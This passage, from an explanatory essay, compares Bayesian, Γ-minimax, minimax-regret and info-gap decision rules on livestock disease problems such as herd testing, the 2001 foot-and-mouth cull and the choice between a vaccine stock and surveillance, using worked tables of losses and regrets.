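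The Bayesian answer matches for a similar reason. A prior with a mean of 0.0016 implies that about 31% of herds contain an infected animal, and so does a fixed r of 0.00148. Troffaes and Gosling do not find the match surprising, because the two planners are about equally pessimistic. More optimistic priors led to fewer tests.

### The minimax-regret solution

Regret is the extra expected loss over the best policy at the same r. If no animals are infected, the best policy is one test, with an expected loss of 100. Five tests cost 16,000 plus about 500 in false alarms, so their regret is about 16,400. If r is 0.00148, the best policy is ten tests, and the regret of five tests is 21,200.

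| Animals tested | Regret if r = 0 | Regret if r = 0.00148 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 93,800 | 93,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 75,200 | 75,200 |
| 4 | 9,300 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 5 | 16,400 | 21,200 | 21,200 |
| 6 | 25,500 | 12,900 | 25,500 |
| 10 | 81,900 | 0 | 81,900 |

Running five tests per herd keeps the larger of the two regrets as low as possible. The two would be equal, at about 18,900, if inspectors ran six tests on 28% of herds and five on the rest.

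Minimax regret differs from Γ-minimax because it also counts the money wasted on testing when there is no infection. Running ten tests instead of nine saves only about 140 at the top of the range and costs 17,100 more if no animals are infected. A Γ-minimax planner runs the tenth test anyway, but ten tests are worse than even one under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object to letting a tiny improvement in the worst scenario outweigh large savings elsewhere.

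But minimax regret also ignores most of the range. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under certain convexity conditions, a minimax choice of n quantities depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. Here the planner chooses one quantity, and the answer depends only on the two ends of the range. The result is about the same as assuming that r is in the middle of the range, at 0.00074, since a Bayesian who was certain of that value would also run five tests. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives an exact version of this result for a choice between a familiar policy and an uncertain new one. Minimax regret then gives the same answer as a Bayesian whose estimate for the new policy is the midpoint of its possible range.

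A planner who prefers break-even tests could skip choosing a rule and ask only whether r is above about 1 in 900. Above that point, ten tests cost less than five.

### How little is at stake

When r is 0.00148, the expected loss is 3.00 million with ten tests, 3.02 million with five and 3.09 million with none. Ten tests save at most 3% because such a small sample rarely includes an infected animal. They prevent 176,000 in outbreak losses, but testing and destroying extra herds costs 82,000.

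Uncertainty about the other inputs matters far more than the 0.02 million difference between five tests and ten. Iskandar used weaker tests and wide ranges for r and the outbreak cost, and found that the probability that ten tests have an expected loss above 3 million could be anywhere from zero to 48%. The upper bound rose to 53% when he made no assumption about how test accuracy was related to r and the outbreak cost.

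A better option, such as cheaper testing, would also matter more than a better decision rule. If testing cost a flat 100 per animal, a quarter of the animal's value, instead of a price that rises steeply with each test, testing the whole herd would have an expected loss of about 71,000 at an r of 0.00148. The best policy at the original prices has an expected loss of 3.00 million. With the flat price, a Γ-minimax planner would test all 250 animals and a minimax-regret planner would test 245. Maximality would not rule out any number of tests from 0 to 250.

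The rules can perform similarly in less specialised problems too. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices between three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the expected cost would have averaged 0.325. Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared info-gap theory with a related method called robust decision making in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, and found that the two led to similar but not identical climate policies.

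### The choice of cull in 2001

The rules also largely agree on a real decision. Two of the four culling policies that Shea and colleagues compared for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic can be ruled out immediately. Under all three patterns of spread, culling only on infected farms costs more than also culling dangerous contacts, and culling everything within 3 km costs more than culling on neighbouring farms. Manski notes that decision theorists agree on rejecting such options, and that choosing between the remaining ones is harder.

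| Policy | Worst cost (£ million) | Largest regret (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected farms and dangerous contacts | 1,901 | 739 |
| The same, plus neighbouring farms | 1,162 | 157 |

Culling on neighbouring farms has the lowest average cost, the lowest worst-case cost and the smallest regret. Assuming the other two patterns are equally likely, the milder policy would be cheaper on average only if the probability of the 2001 pattern were below 11%.

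An info-gap planner could still disagree. Suppose the planner's best estimate was short-range spread, and widening the range added first the long-range pattern and then the 2001 pattern. Culling on neighbouring farms would be more robust if the critical cost were £1.5 billion, but the milder policy would be more robust if it were £300 million.

The objective can matter more than any of these rules, and a decision rule will not settle a disagreement between officials about what to minimise. The figures above count only the value of lost livestock, and Shea and colleagues warn that other objectives can significantly change the recommendation. Bradbury and colleagues expected that officials who wanted the shortest epidemic would tend to favour severe culling, and that those who wanted to cull the fewest animals might favour mass vaccination. *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level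 and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions* (Marsot, Rautureau and colleagues, 2014) compared seven strategies in France using separate measures of impact for the government, the food industry and public opinion.

### Vaccine or surveillance

The choice of decision rule matters more when the options fail in different circumstances. In the inspection problem, one test and ten tests both do badly when many herds are infected. By contrast, a vaccine stock for one serotype is useless if another disease arrives, while general surveillance helps a little against almost any disease.

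Suppose the two measures cost the same each year and a ministry can afford only one. The table gives invented losses from an outbreak. With neither measure, these would be £2 billion and £6 billion.

| Option | Outbreak of the stocked serotype | Outbreak of another disease |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine stock | £0.8 billion | £6.0 billion |
| Surveillance | £1.8 billion | £5.7 billion |

If u is the chance that the next outbreak is another disease, the expected losses in billions of pounds are:

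Vaccine stock: 0.8 + 5.2u

Surveillance: 1.8 + 3.9u

The vaccine and surveillance have the same expected cost when u is 77%. A Bayesian buys the vaccine if their average estimate of u is below 77%, and pays for surveillance if it is above. If u could be anything from 0% to 100%, a Γ-minimax planner chooses surveillance, because its highest expected cost is £5.7 billion, compared with £6.0 billion for the vaccine. A minimax-regret planner buys the vaccine, because it can cost at most £0.3 billion more than surveillance, whereas surveillance can cost up to £1.0 billion more than the vaccine. Maximality allows either, because neither has the lower expected cost at every value of u.

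The table leaves out the risk that surveillance fails because farmers do not report sick animals. Surveillance depends heavily on these reports, and Webb (2025), in *Growing concerns that bluetongue infections may be going unreported*, described fears that farmers were not always making them. If surveillance saved nothing in an outbreak of another disease, the vaccine would be at least as good in both columns and the rules would no longer conflict.

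A mistake also costs more if the ministry cannot reverse it. Inspectors can change the number of tests for the next herd, but a ministry cannot turn a stock of vaccine into one for a different serotype. Suppose an outbreak has a 4% chance of occurring each year and the stocked serotype is the only real threat. Choosing surveillance would then raise the expected loss by £40 million a year. A ministry that reviewed its choice annually could limit that increase, while one tied to a ten-year programme could add £400 million to its expected loss.

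The choice of strategy can also depend on how a planner weighs rare, very large outbreaks. In *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs of infrequent*, Smith, Webb and colleagues (2025) simulated foot-and-mouth disease in US cattle 304,900 times for each of ten strategies. Under the fixed strategies, officials started every control measure at the first report, while under the adaptive ones they added measures only if the outbreak kept growing. The results were similar in about 97.5% of outbreaks, but in the largest 2.5% the adaptive strategies led to more infected farms and longer epidemics. A planner who looked at a typical outbreak would therefore have no reason to prefer either approach, but one who focused on the worst outbreaks would choose a fixed strategy.

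Even then, the ranking by cost depended on what the researchers counted. For the official US strategy, the adaptive version was cheaper in the largest outbreaks if officials culled no recovered or vaccinated animals afterwards, but more expensive if they culled all the infected ones. The cost figures exclude outbreaks that were still going after a year, which were more common under the adaptive strategies, so they probably understate the relative cost of those strategies.

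### Inputs chosen to get an answer

When the options are this different, an official who already prefers one can often choose inputs that favour it. With a critical cost of £3 billion, the vaccine stock is robust to a u of up to 42% and surveillance to only 31%, so an info-gap planner buys the vaccine. With £5 billion, surveillance is slightly more robust, at 82% compared with 81%. Neither critical cost is obviously unreasonable. A Γ-minimax planner would also switch to the vaccine if persuaded that u could not exceed 70%.

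Minimax regret can be manipulated in a different way, because its recommendation can depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a supporter of surveillance adds a third option, a laboratory for unknown diseases. It would do nothing against the stocked serotype, leaving a loss of £2.0 billion, but would cut the loss from another disease to £4.6 billion. The largest regrets are now £1.4 billion for the vaccine, £1.1 billion for surveillance and £1.2 billion for the laboratory. Adding the laboratory therefore switches the ministry's choice from the vaccine to surveillance, even though the laboratory is not built.

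Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable option can make minimax regret choose any existing option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary also find that measuring regret against the median option, instead of the best one, makes the method less vulnerable to extreme added options, though it would not have prevented the switch here. A Bayesian's ranking of two options does not change when a third is added, but a Bayesian can get the same result by adjusting the prior.

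### A test on past decisions

Researchers could find out how often the rules disagree in practice by applying them to decisions that governments have already faced. Most research on past outbreaks is about which policy would have worked best. For example, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, concluded that culling on all neighbouring farms was the best national policy for the 2001 epidemic. That finding is useful for choosing a cull, but it doesn't show which decision rule would have led officials to the right policy given what they knew in February 2001.

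*Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* comes closer. It ranks control measures week by week for the 2001 British epidemic and a 2010 outbreak in Miyazaki, Japan, first with the estimates available at the time and then with those from the end of the outbreak. Researchers could extend this by giving separate teams the same early data and list of options, with each team using a different decision rule. Each team would have to fix its prior, range or critical cost before seeing any results.

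The sample would also need decisions about vaccine stocks, border tests and staffing in countries where no outbreak followed. If researchers studied only outbreaks, the most cautious rule would look best because its wasted spending in years without outbreaks would not count. Where two rules recommended different actions, researchers would have to use simulations to estimate the cost of the action the government did not take.

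If the rules almost always recommended the same action, the choice between them would matter little in practice. If they often differed, researchers could compare the resulting losses. If one rule did better in three-quarters of the disagreements, about 30 disagreements would probably be enough to detect this. With the rules differing in one case in five, that would take about 150 decisions, which 30 countries could supply with five each. If the better rule did better only 60% of the time, researchers would need nearly 200 disagreements, or about 1,000 decisions. They would also learn little about rare catastrophes by counting how often each rule did better, because a rule could do better in most comparisons and still lose more money overall through a single outbreak.
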